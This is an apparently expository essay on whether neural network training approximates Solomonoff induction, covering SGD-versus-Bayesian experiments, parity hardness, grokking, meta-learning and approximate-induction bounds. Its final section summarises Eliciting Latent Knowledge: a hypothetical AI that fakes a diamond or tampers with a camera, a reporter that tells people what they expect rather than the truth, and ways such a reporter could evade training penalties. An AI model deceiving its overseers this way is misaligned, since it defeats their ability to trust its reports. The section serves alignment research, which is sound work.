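Researchers who regard deep learning as a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction usually argue from the volume of parameter space. They treat parameter settings as programs. If simple functions fill more of the space, a search that starts at random and stops when it fits the data is more likely to end at a simple one. The argument assumes that the network can act somewhat like a universal machine with limited resources, which is in doubt for many designs. It also assumes that the search ends in different regions roughly in proportion to their volume.

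Critics object to that last step. Updating a prior on data and searching locally are different algorithms, and a region can be large even if no downhill path leads into it from a typical start. The wheel is a standard example. People can come up with this simple idea by thinking about transport, but evolution hardly ever produces wheels because it works through small changes that each have to be useful. On this view, training favors the most efficient solution it can reach by modifying what the network already does, which may be far from the most efficient solution overall.

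Defenders reply that small local steps can add up to a search that isn't local. Someone designing a car might first work out a design in which the wheels turn by themselves, then use it as the starting point for a design with an engine. What someone has already learned determines which problem they try next, and their rules for choosing the next problem can improve with practice. This argument is plausible for a system that chooses its own problems, but it applies less well to ordinary training on a fixed dataset, where engineers choose the examples and the error measure in advance.

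The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The defenders accept that what training can find matters a great deal, and they offer the volume argument as a simplified first approximation. The critics say there is little evidence about whether Bayesian learning with networks would generalize well or badly, because nearly all the successes of deep learning come from gradient training. Researchers can at least measure how closely Bayesian learning and gradient training agree on small problems.

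### How often training finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that training finds with those that Bayesian sampling would produce. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They trained it on 10,000 images until it made no errors on them, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated those 100 answers as the function the network had learned, and counted how often each function appeared across a million runs from different random starts.

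For the Bayesian side, Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers. They could not use the more direct method of drawing random parameters and keeping only the settings that fit all 10,000 training images, because such settings are far too rare.

There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible ways to label the test images. The same few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probabilities for each of these labelings typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average probability across all possible labelings was about 10^(−30). The trained networks mislabeled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Bayesian samples 1.61%.

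Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several other training methods, for networks designed for images, and for a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that these networks generalize mainly because of the network prior, and that the details of training have a secondary influence. Their results are the best direct evidence for the volume argument. The probabilities match function by function, so similar error rates alone don't explain the agreement.

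The neural tangent kernel, another mathematical approximation, shows why that matters. It describes gradient training of infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. Its error rate was 1.69%, between the other two, but ordinary training had only a 65.8% chance of finding a function that the kernel also found. The kernel almost never produced some functions that ordinary training found often.

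The study's conclusion is limited in two ways. The Bayesian results come from an approximation for very wide networks, and Mingard and colleagues mention 2020 work by Florian Wenzel and others that used a different approximation for networks of finite width and found larger differences. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so two learners could agree closely on them and still disagree on photographs of digits painted on a wall.

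### Where the match breaks down

Mingard explains in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), that the close match depends on parameters outside the final layer staying near their starting values, as they do in very wide networks. Training then mostly adjusts how the network combines features it already had. If we treat those features as fixed inputs, the final layer is a larger version of the two-weight model, where repeated training reproduced the posterior exactly.

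Many useful networks do change their features during training. Mingard describes a five-layer network that learned to recognize images of digits. With the earlier layers frozen at their random starting values, it needed at least 1,000 units in its final layer to fit the training set. When training could change every layer, 20 units were enough.

Mingard also reports unpublished experiments with a small image network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals. The network and the matching Gaussian process differed by only 1.4 percentage points in overall performance, but they often got different images right. The Bayesian samples mislabeled two images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks mislabeled them only about 5% of the time. He concludes that the network prior isn't enough to explain generalization in such cases.

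Training can also do better than sampling from the Bayesian posterior. Mingard tested digit recognition with networks in the chaotic regime, where the starting parameters have a large spread. A single draw from the posterior mislabeled 41% of the images on average, while a trained network mislabeled 9.8%. A majority vote among many draws would have had an error rate of about 10%, close to that of the single trained network. His explanation is that training learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and these outweigh much of the random variation left over from the starting parameters.

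There are also theoretical reasons to expect a mismatch. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the hypothesis that training samples from the Bayesian posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". SGD with carefully scaled random noise added to each step would in principle sample from the posterior, but only after an unrealistically long time. In a run of practical length, it might move to the nearest good solution and stay there, much as ordinary training does.

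*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a formula for the distribution that SGD's parameters eventually settle into. The formula puts all the probability on a thin slice of the parameter space, whereas the Bayesian posterior gives some probability to every region, so the distance between the two distributions is infinite by the usual measure. They could still give similar predictions, because many parameter settings compute the same function.

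*Almost Bayesian* (2025) reports an experiment that supports a partial match between SGD and Bayesian learning. The experiment trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then sorted the solutions into clusters and compared their frequencies with an approximate Bayesian posterior. SGD favored one cluster more than the posterior did. The two agreed almost completely after tempering, an adjustment that enlarges or shrinks the differences between probabilities across the whole distribution. But the amount of tempering was chosen by comparing values on the same experiment, and the posterior estimate relied on a local search with added noise. The result is consistent with a simple relation between SGD and Bayesian learning, but a two-dimensional toy problem can't show that the relation holds for large networks.

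### A short rule that gradient training can't find

The two procedures differ more sharply on parity rules. A parity rule selects some of the input bits and labels the input 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. For d-bit inputs, there are 2^d such rules, one for each subset of the bits, so d bits are enough to specify one.

Linear algebra finds the subset quickly. Let s₁ be 1 if the first bit is in the subset and 0 otherwise, and define the others in the same way. Each labeled example then gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1, and 111 has label 0. Then

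s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Comparing the first equation with the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the rule is the parity of the first and third bits. With 100-bit inputs, slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes about a million simple operations. Bounded Solomonoff induction also needs only about 100 examples, plus a few for the rest of the program.

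Gradient training has trouble with parities because the gradient is an average over examples, and that average contains almost no information about which parity rule is correct. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that has identified 99 of 100 relevant bits still predicts no better than chance and gets no sign that it is close.

This becomes a theorem in the statistical query model, where a learner never sees individual examples. It asks for the average of some quantity over all examples and receives an answer that is correct to within a tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the main step. A query can detect a parity rule only if the quantity it measures correlates with that rule by at least about τ. For a quantity between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parity rules add up to at most 1, so one query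 can detect at most 1/τ² rules. With a tolerance of 0.001, that is at most a million rules per query. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 parity rules on 100 bits, so testing them all would take more than 10^24 queries.

The linear algebra method is not subject to this limit because it uses exact individual examples. It would fail if even a small share of the labels were wrong, since a single false equation can spoil the solution. Nobody knows any fast method for learning parity with noisy labels.

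Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two gaps in the statistical query argument. It allows the errors in the answers to be the worst possible for the learner, while the errors in real gradients are random. It also shows only that each learning method fails on some parity rule, which may differ between methods. In practice, networks also fail on the parity of all the bits, which is a single rule fixed in advance.

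They prove that this failure occurs in networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) and random starting weights, when training adds random noise to each step. Such a network can compute the parity of k bits with only k + 1 units. But unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as network size, grows exponentially with k, the trained network's output has almost no correlation with the correct label.

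This happens because the gradient is very small. Its size depends on how strongly a unit's on/off state correlates with the parity of k bits, and for random weights the average squared correlation is less than 6e^(−k/4). The typical correlation is below 1 in 100,000 for 100 bits and below 1 in 10 billion for 200 bits. The noise outweighs a signal this weak, so the parameters wander at random.

Some kinds of search can find this rule easily. Suppose a program for the parity of all the bits takes 30 bits to write on our universal machine and needs 12,000 steps to label 60 examples. Levin's search, which gives shorter programs more time, would reach it in phase 44, after about 1.5 × 10^15 steps. Training Grok 4 took more than 300 billion times as many operations. Brute-force search through short programs would easily beat gradient training here, though it is hopeless for almost everything networks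 do well.

Shoshani and Shamir add that the result can't hold for every network. In earlier theoretical work, researchers designed networks that can learn any parity with SGD. They built a general-purpose computer into the network and chose starting parameters that make it carry out the linear algebra. Similarly, a language model already trained to write programs might solve a parity problem by writing one. So a short rule that a network can't learn from random starting parameters can be easy for one that has already learned something else.

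### Training on small parities

Networks do learn parities that involve only a few of the input bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks of many designs on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. With a suitable step size, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for every combination of network design and problem size.

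Four relevant bits can be chosen from 30 in 27,405 ways. Identifying the right choice takes about 15 bits of information, so 15 or 20 examples would be enough for an ideal learner. The number of steps gradient training took grew roughly as a power of the input length, and that power was proportional to the number of relevant bits. This is close to the statistical query limit for learners of this type, which is about n^k queries for k relevant bits out of n.

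The error hardly changed during most of the training, then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the network was searching randomly through parameter settings, as this pattern might suggest. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, yet none of a million runs finished unusually early. A random search should also take time exponential in the input length, however few of the bits matter.

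The relevant bits have a slightly larger gradient than the others from the first step, and training gradually amplifies the difference. This progress doesn't show up in the error until it is nearly complete. Even when gradient training ends with the correct rule, it is quite unlike a random draw from the posterior, because it finds the rule by following this small difference in gradient. The time it needs depends on how small the difference is.

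Intermediate answers can strengthen the signal. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that ordinary networks need about d^(k−1) steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d, for k of at least 2. If a model sees part of a worked answer that accounts for one of three relevant bits, only a two-bit parity remains. With 1,000 input bits, that would reduce the estimate from about a million steps to about a thousand, ignoring constant factors, even though the final rule is the same length.

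### Two rules of equal length

Mingard's thesis includes parity experiments on seven-bit inputs. There are seven ways to choose one bit out of seven, and seven ways to choose six, by leaving one out. So if the machine's language has a short command for parity, a rule that copies one bit and a rule that takes the parity of six bits need descriptions of almost equal length.

The parameters of Mingard's network could take only a few discrete values, and the network expressed each function as a list of conditions such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off", outputting 1 if any condition held. Copying a bit takes one condition. The parity of six bits takes 32, one for each way an odd number of them can be on. The network learned parities of up to four bits with enough data, but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. With a penalty on large weights, it learned the one-bit rule perfectly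 from 64 examples.

Suppose the training set consists of the 64 inputs whose first bit equals the parity of the other six. "Copy the first bit" and "take the parity of the other six" both fit it, but they disagree on all 64 remaining inputs. Only the first bit correlates with the label on its own, so from the start of training the gradient points toward copying it. Judging by Mingard's results, the network would almost certainly learn to copy the first bit. If the designer wanted the parity rule, the network would be wrong on every new input, and description length would have been of little help in predicting this.

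Local search is only part of the cause. Mingard also sampled parameters with a method that approximates Bayesian updating, and it too failed on the large parities, because so few parameter settings compute them. His version of gradient training had similar learning curves. In this network, then, the prior and the search both favor copying, and neither preference matches simplicity as measured by program length.

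### Memorizing first and generalizing later

Sometimes training replaces an easily found solution with a better one. In these cases, the network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves suddenly. Alethea Power and others described this effect in 2022 and named it grokking. Barak and colleagues later observed it in some of their parity experiments with small training sets.

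The best-understood case is addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A small transformer might train on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the rest. After much more training on the same pairs, its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumps to nearly 100%.

Researchers who examined the parameters found that the network had learned an algorithm based on angles. It places each number at a point on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles, and it does this for several circles on which the numbers wrap around at different rates. To choose an answer for a + b, it gives each candidate c a score that adds up terms of the form

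cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is the rate for one of the circles. When c is the correct answer, every term equals 1. For other candidates, the terms partly cancel out. The circles are absent while the network is only memorizing and appear around the time it starts to generalize.

The general method has a much shorter description than a table of 3,800 stored answers, which takes about 26,000 bits at 6.8 bits each. If a program for modular addition takes 200 bits more than one that guesses at random, an ideal learner would prefer it after about 30 examples. The network had all 3,800 examples from the start and still took thousands of steps to switch. Since the data didn't change during the delay, a Bayesian posterior wouldn't have changed either, so the delay comes entirely from the search.

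Grokking shows that training can move from a memorized solution to a general algorithm that nobody programmed, but it is weaker evidence for a general preference for short programs. The main pressure toward the new solution comes from weight decay, which engineers added deliberately. Weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters after the training error has almost vanished, and the angle method can fit the data with smaller weights. The angle method is also longer than it needs to be as a program, since a program could add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. But it suits a network that works by multiplying and adding, so the case supports a preference for solutions that the network can compute with small weights.

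### Whether the starting point matters

The ideal learner's conclusions depend only on its prior and the data. If different runs of gradient training on the same data reach the same result, we can hope to predict that result from the network's design and the data. Otherwise, we also need to know the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

In the parity experiments by Barak and colleagues, the random starting parameters largely determined how long training took, while the random choice of examples made little difference. All the runs were learning the same rule, so they don't show that the starting parameters also affect which rule a network learns.

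In Shaw and colleagues' experiment, the starting point affected the result, since only the network that started from the hand-built solution could handle longer strings. Engineers routinely start training from models that have already learned something else, though nobody trains large models from hand-built parity solutions.

In the digit experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the starting point had a moderate effect. About half of the runs gave the same answers on all 100 test images, and most of the others ended at one of a few tens of functions. The runs were very consistent, given 10^30 possibilities, but they were tested on familiar kinds of input, where the data largely determine the answer. In the two-weight model, every run gives the same output on the training example, and the runs differ only on the new input.

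### Building programs piece by piece

A more ambitious hypothesis is that deep learning succeeds because training assembles programs out of simple, reusable parts, which might explain how local search could find good programs. Its supporters cite modular addition and networks that classify photographs. In one well-studied image network, units in early layers respond to edges, later units combine these into curves and textures, and a unit that responds to cars gets its input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for many different objects.

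Every known version of Solomonoff induction that covers all programs is far too slow, so if training does something similar, it must use a shortcut that nobody has identified. Training also uses only the error and its gradient, so something must make simple programs easier to reach without measuring their length. Supporters of the hypothesis suggest that programs with shared parts lie near each other in parameter space, with the simpler ones on the way to the more complex ones. Training would then build up a program in stages without listing the alternatives. They describe this explanation as speculative.

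They also acknowledge that it isn't clear what "near each other" means. Programs are discrete, and changing one instruction can change everything a program does, while a network's behavior changes smoothly with its parameters. If we move gradually from a network that clearly runs one program to one that clearly runs another, there may be no definite point at which the first program becomes the second.

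Some critics think the hypothesis has very little content. Any function a computer can calculate is a program, so learning a program might be just another name for fitting a curve. Supporters answer that fitting a polynomial also produces a program in this sense, but it searches a narrow class chosen in advance, while networks can learn almost any kind of structure. A specialist in automatic programming agreed that network training searches for fairly simple solutions made of parts, and was surprised that anyone doubted it. The specialist expected these solutions to be about as orderly as biological organisms or programs that evolve by random variation and selection. They would have many reusable parts with many messy connections between them, and would be simple but not the simplest possible.

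The parity of 100 bits is an ideal case of a program made from reusable parts, since it applies one two-bit operation 99 times. But a network that has correctly combined 50 of the bits has the same error as one that has combined none, so building half of the program doesn't reduce the error. If training does build programs piece by piece, it can do so only where each piece reduces the error on its own, or where the training data include the intermediate steps, as the worked answers did. Knowing that a rule is short tells us little about whether it has such pieces.

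## Networks trained on the output of random programs

Gradient training might produce a network that imitates Solomonoff induction even if training itself works quite differently. The network would do this after training, while it reads a new sequence.

A network can still adapt to a sequence after training has fixed its parameters, because its input includes everything it has read so far. If a language model reads three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, it will probably continue with the fourth word's translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they use the term meta-learning for training a network to do it well. Those who train networks on the output of random programs want in-context learning to imitate Solomonoff induction, and they use gradient training only to produce a network that learns this way.

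A network with fixed parameters is a frozen predictor across sequences, but within a sequence it sees each correct symbol before predicting the next one, as an online predictor does. If its predictions matched the ideal mixture's, the error bound would limit its total loss on each sequence. However, it would start every sequence with the same weights, like the restarted learner that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, so it could repeat a 30-bit mistake in every new context.

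### Why the best prediction is a Bayesian average

Suppose we generate training data with programs A to D from the first example, choosing each program in proportion to its weight. Of 15,000 sequences, about 8,000 come from A, 4,000 from B, 2,000 from C and 1,000 from D. The network receives the bits but no label showing which program printed them.

About 5,000 of these sequences begin with 0101. The 4,000 from B continue with a 0, and the 1,000 from D continue with a 1. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share, so the best prediction assigns a probability of 4/5 to a 0. The Bayesian mixture assigned the same probability after updating on the same four bits, but the network doesn't need to store a weight for any program.

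This works for any collection of sources. The training data as a whole follow the Bayesian mixture ξ of the sources, with each source's share of the sequences as its prior weight. For any predictor ρ,

average log loss of ρ = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ).

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. D(ξ‖ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss, in bits, from predicting with ρ instead of ξ. It is zero only when the two give the same probabilities, so lowering the loss toward its minimum brings the network closer to the mixture.

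### Sampling programs instead of running them all

If the sources are random programs, the mixture is a version of Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained networks on the output of such programs. Calculating M(x) for a given x requires running every program, but drawing a random sequence from M requires running only one, on a tape of coin tosses. Training on many of these samples does the calculation in advance, though the cryptographic limits still apply because training is a feasible computation.

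Grau-Moya and colleagues used a variant of a deliberately tiny programming language. Its seven instructions move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, begin or end a loop, and print the current number. They built programs by drawing instructions at random, ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and stopped it after it had printed 256 symbols. The programs had no access to random numbers, so each program always printed the same sequence. Because the seven instructions were equally likely, each instruction adds log2 7, or about 2.8 bits, to a program's length.

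Most of the outputs were very regular, and only about one program in 5,000 printed anything more complicated. Grau-Moya and colleagues later found a way to choose instructions that produced 137 times as many interesting sequences, though they had not yet retrained their networks on these sequences. They proved that changing the choice of instructions in this way still gives a universal prior, but for a different universal machine.

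The experiments tested five network designs, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward: a plain version, one with an added stack for storing symbols, one with an added tape for the same purpose, and the LSTM, which retains information for longer. The fifth was the transformer. The smallest network had 898 parameters and the largest, a transformer, had 4.7 million. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total.

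Those 64 million samples are a small sample of the possible programs. About 282 million sequences of ten instructions are possible, so any particular sequence would probably not appear even once. The averaging argument also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the mixture and find it in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. For longer programs, a network has to generalize from other programs, so its predictions depend on the biases of its design and training as well as on the prior that generated the data.

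### How close the networks came

To check whether a network has learned a Bayesian mixture, researchers need to know what the mixture would predict. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore also trained networks on a simpler kind of source, in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits. The number of bits that matter can depend on their values. For example, a source might use only the last bit if it is 0 but the last two if it is 1. An efficient algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the exact Bayesian mixture over all such sources up to a chosen depth (24 bits in this study).

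The large transformer and the large LSTM did about as well as this exact mixture. On a sample sequence, the transformer's predictions nearly matched the mixture's at every step. This is good evidence that gradient training can produce a network that averages over hypotheses as it processes a sequence. However, these sources are much simpler than programs in general, and about half of those sampled were biased coins.

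For random programs, nobody can calculate the exact mixture, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on its loss. For each sequence, they took the program that printed it, removed the instructions that didn't affect the output, and counted the bits in the rest. A ten-instruction program gives a limit of 28 bits for the whole sequence, while assigning equal probability to the 17 possible symbols would lose 1,046 bits over 256 symbols.

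All the networks had a lower average loss than this limit, although their training data didn't include the programs, and larger networks generally did better. But the limit is loose because it counts only one program per sequence. If a thousand ten-instruction programs print the same sequence, their combined weight limits the mixture's loss to about 18 bits instead of 28. The result shows that the networks learned many of the patterns in the data, but it doesn't measure how close they came to Solomonoff's predictions.

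Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks trained on random programs on other problems, without further training. One set contained 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. Transformers transferred best to these tasks and were slightly more accurate than a predictor that guesses evenly among the symbols. LSTMs transferred best to sources whose next bit depends on the last few bits. The networks had evidently learned something reusable, but guessing evenly is a weak standard, since any predictor that uses repetition should beat it.

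Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols usually did badly when tested on sequences of 1,024, while the LSTMs did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues mainly attribute this to the transformers' positional encodings, which represent each symbol's position and don't generalize to positions absent from training. The ideal mixture doesn't have this problem, because its error bound holds for output of any length. So a transformer can closely match a Bayesian mixture over the lengths it trained on and still diverge from it on longer sequences from the same sources.

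### Small average errors and rare sources

Since no real network reaches the minimum loss exactly, Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine which guarantees survive when a network only comes close. They write η for an upper limit on D(ξ‖ρ), the network's average extra loss over a whole sequence, in bits. (They report that AI tools helped to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked.)

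Consider a source that supplies a share w of the training sequences. By the error bound, the exact mixture loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than a predictor that knows the source. For the network, Li and Teng prove a limit of about

1.58 × (log2(1/w) + η/w) bits.

If w is 2^(−20), or about one sequence in a million, and η is 0.001 bits, then the first term in the parentheses is 20 and the second is 0.001 × 2^20, or about 1,049. Ignoring the constant factor, the mixture loses at most 20 bits on this source, but a network that is almost perfect on average could lose about a thousand.

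Such a large loss is possible because the source is rare. An extra 1,049 bits on one sequence in 2^20 adds only 0.001 bits to the average training loss, so correcting the problem would hardly lower it.

Li and Teng also show that the second term is unavoidable in general. Suppose the rare source always prints the same sequence, and its opening has a probability of 2^(−20) in the training data as a whole. We can change the ideal predictor to give 50:50 predictions for the next 1,048 bits after that opening, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Its average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits, but it now predicts 1,048 bits of a predictable sequence no better than chance. With Solomonoff's prior, infinitely many computable sources allow errors of this order, and because a source with description length K has a weight of about 2^(−K), the possible error grows exponentially with K.

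By contrast, if we average over the sources in their training proportions, the extra loss is at most η, or 0.001 bits here. Li and Teng suggest that this difference helps explain why language models can do well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. A low average loss permits their worst case, but a real network might do much better on a rare source if it has learned a method that also works for common ones.

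Their theorem about shifts covers the cases in between. Suppose the sources appear in different proportions after training, and let C be the largest factor by which any source's share has grown. The network's average extra loss, compared with an ideal mixture for the new proportions, is at most about 1.58 × (log2 C + Cη). For η = 0.001, the sum in parentheses is as follows:

| Largest increase in any source's share (C) | log2 C | Cη | Sum, in bits |
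|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2^20 | 20 | 1,049 | 1,069 |

The last row includes the case where every test sequence comes from the rare source above. If a source was absent from the training data, no value of C is large enough, so the theorem gives no limit.

Developers can use this result to protect a rare but important family of tasks. If they add data until the family supplies 1% of the training sequences, the sum is at most 6.7 bits, however rare the family was before. This assumes the network reaches the same η on the new data.

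The choice of universal machine matters more for an approximate predictor than for the exact mixture. Li and Teng show that if switching machines changes description lengths by up to c bits, a source's share can grow by a factor of up to 4^c. With c = 10, that factor is 2^20, which again allows an error on the order of 1,049 bits, while the exact mixture's bound changes by only about ten bits. With the 1,000-bit translators considered earlier, the bound on the network's error would be far too large to be useful.

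### From random programs to human text

The averaging argument also applies to language models, which learn to predict human text. If we treat each document as the output of a source, such as a certain kind of writer on a certain subject, a model with the lowest possible loss would predict like a Bayesian mixture over these sources. As it read a document, it would give more weight to the kinds of source that could have written it. (Developers usually go on to train language models for other goals, such as producing answers that people prefer, which this argument doesn't cover.)

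In this mixture, however, a source's starting weight is its share of the training text instead of 2^(−length). Legal contracts therefore start with more weight than the output of a random ten-instruction program, because they are far more common in the text, even though their conventions would take a longer program to state. If two rules fit all the examples in a prompt, then by this argument the one that is more common in similar text gets more weight. That may often be the simpler rule, because people like simple rules, but it doesn't have to be.

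Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the in-context abilities of language models could be seen as a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They consider human text an advantage because it matches the tasks people care about better than random programs do. They also propose mixing random-program data into ordinary training sets. This would give short programs a definite share of the data, so Li and Teng's theorem would limit the error on those programs as a group.

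Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that minimizing the training loss does not by itself lead to Solomonoff induction. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training data, whatever that distribution is. Nothing in the loss lists programs or weights them by 2^(−length). In the experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, that weighting came from the program that generated the data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, but argue that something besides the loss, such as the data or the network's design, would have to cause it.

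Zenil and colleagues mainly criticize a stronger claim by Wan and Mei, that minimizing a language model's loss approximates Solomonoff's prior. They describe Wan and Mei as turning a trained model into a program that prints a given text. The program contains the model, a decoder and a compressed version of the text, and the better the model predicts the text, the shorter the compressed version is. If the model's loss on the text is 1,000 bits, the program needs about 1,000 bits plus the code for the model and the decoder. A lower loss gives a shorter program, which contributes more weight to M.

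But M also includes every other program that prints the text, and a shorter model-based program doesn't show that the others contribute little. According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei's later version explicitly assumes that the model-based programs supply nearly all of M. Without this assumption, the construction gives only a lower bound on M, as any compression program would.

The objection to the loss is correct and compatible with the results of Grau-Moya and colleagues, who chose their data to supply the missing prior. The objection does not settle what a model trained on human text has learned.

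Zenil and colleagues tested this with the dominance property. A mixture that gives some predictor a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than −log2 0.10, or 3.32 bits, behind that predictor. They had 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict digits in sequences printed by a known class of programs. They compared the models with a simple predictor based on how often each digit had appeared so far. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple predictor, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits.

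Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit leveled off 7 to 13 bits behind it, which would fit mixtures that give the simple predictor a weight between about 1/100 and 1/8,000. Other models kept falling further behind, which would not happen with a mixture that gave the simple predictor any substantial weight. This is evidence against treating those models as broad Bayesian mixtures on this kind of data. It is weaker evidence about how they handle ordinary text, which they were trained on, or about much larger models.

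Zenil and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment relevant to whether favoring short programs improves prediction. They chose 48 target rules from a list of 11,250 and had each method predict the next 64 bits of a rule's output from the first 16. A mixture that weighted the rules by program length got 65.4% of the bits right, while one that gave equal weight to every rule that fit the first 16 bits got 74.8%. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54.4%, but it had no list of candidate rules, and Zenil and colleagues do not present it as a stand-in for a large language model. In this case, having the right rules on the list helped more than weighting them by length, as we would expect from Sterkenburg's criticism.

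## Guessing which rule a trained model will follow

Nobody can list all the rules that a large AI system might learn, as Zenil and colleagues did in their small experiment. People who try to foresee what such a system will learn usually compare two rules, one that the designers intend and one that they fear, and reason as follows:

1. Both rules fit the training data equally well.
2. The learner favors the rule with the shorter description.
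3. The rival rule has the shorter description.
4. The trained model will therefore follow the rival rule wherever the two differ.

We can check for a tie by comparing the two rules' total log loss on the training data. The tie has to be nearly exact. If the intended rule's loss is just 0.01 bits lower per label, its total loss over 10,000 labels is 100 bits lower, which more than cancels a rival's 30-bit lead. Developers can also break a tie by adding data on which the rules disagree. For rules that accept or reject strings, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) defines the length complexity f(c) as the smallest number such that any two different rules with descriptions of size at most c disagree on some string of at most f(c) symbols. Training data that include every string up to that length leave no ties among those rules, though few real tasks make it possible to collect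 every input.

Testing whether a network tends to learn the shorter of two rules means training many copies, from different random starts, on data that fit both rules, whose lengths are known. Existing results give little support to the idea that it does. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) describes transformers that reached 100% accuracy on parity problems like those in training but did about as well as random guessing on strings with a different number of 1s, even though one short program solves both kinds of problem. Networks with the same design, data and training loss also differed widely on longer problems. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, but success varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order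 of the data. The rule for addition is the same length in every run, so its length can't explain the variation.

To test whether the rival rule is shorter, researchers have to measure the length of both rules' descriptions in a language that reflects what the learner can easily represent. They should do this before training, because once they know which rule the model learned, they may be tempted to choose a language that makes that rule look short.

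### Reporting the truth or predicting what people would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a video of the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Those actions might protect the diamond, but they might instead replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

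To tell the difference, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases in which people are sure of the answer, and two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would answer. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

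Whether the translator is simpler than the simulator depends on the predictor. The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's calculations. Suppose people use 10,000 concepts, and the simulator takes a million bits. If the predictor represents the world much as people do, each concept might take 50 bits to locate, and the translator would take 500,000 bits. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or something stranger, each concept might take 200 bits, and the translator would take two million. A more capable predictor could therefore make the translator longer than the simulator.

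Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that developers could add to training to favor the translator, and describe a way each could fail.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favor the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions | The simulator contains a whole model of human reasoning | A huge predictor makes translation longer than simulation |
| Long running time | The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | The human reasoning needed in training may be quick, and translation from a huge predictor slow |
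| Using late steps of the predictor's calculation | The translator needs the diamond's location, which the predictor works out before the video | What a person will believe may become clear before what actually happens |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and answer nonsensically with any other |
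| Inconsistent answers across inputs | The simulator reports tampering only where a person could notice it | A reporter could work out answers that pass the consistency checks |

They found the penalty on running time more promising than the one on length, because they could not rule out a dataset with questions hard enough to force the simulator to do a lot of reasoning that the translator could skip. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could get around this by using the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among the situations that fit the video.

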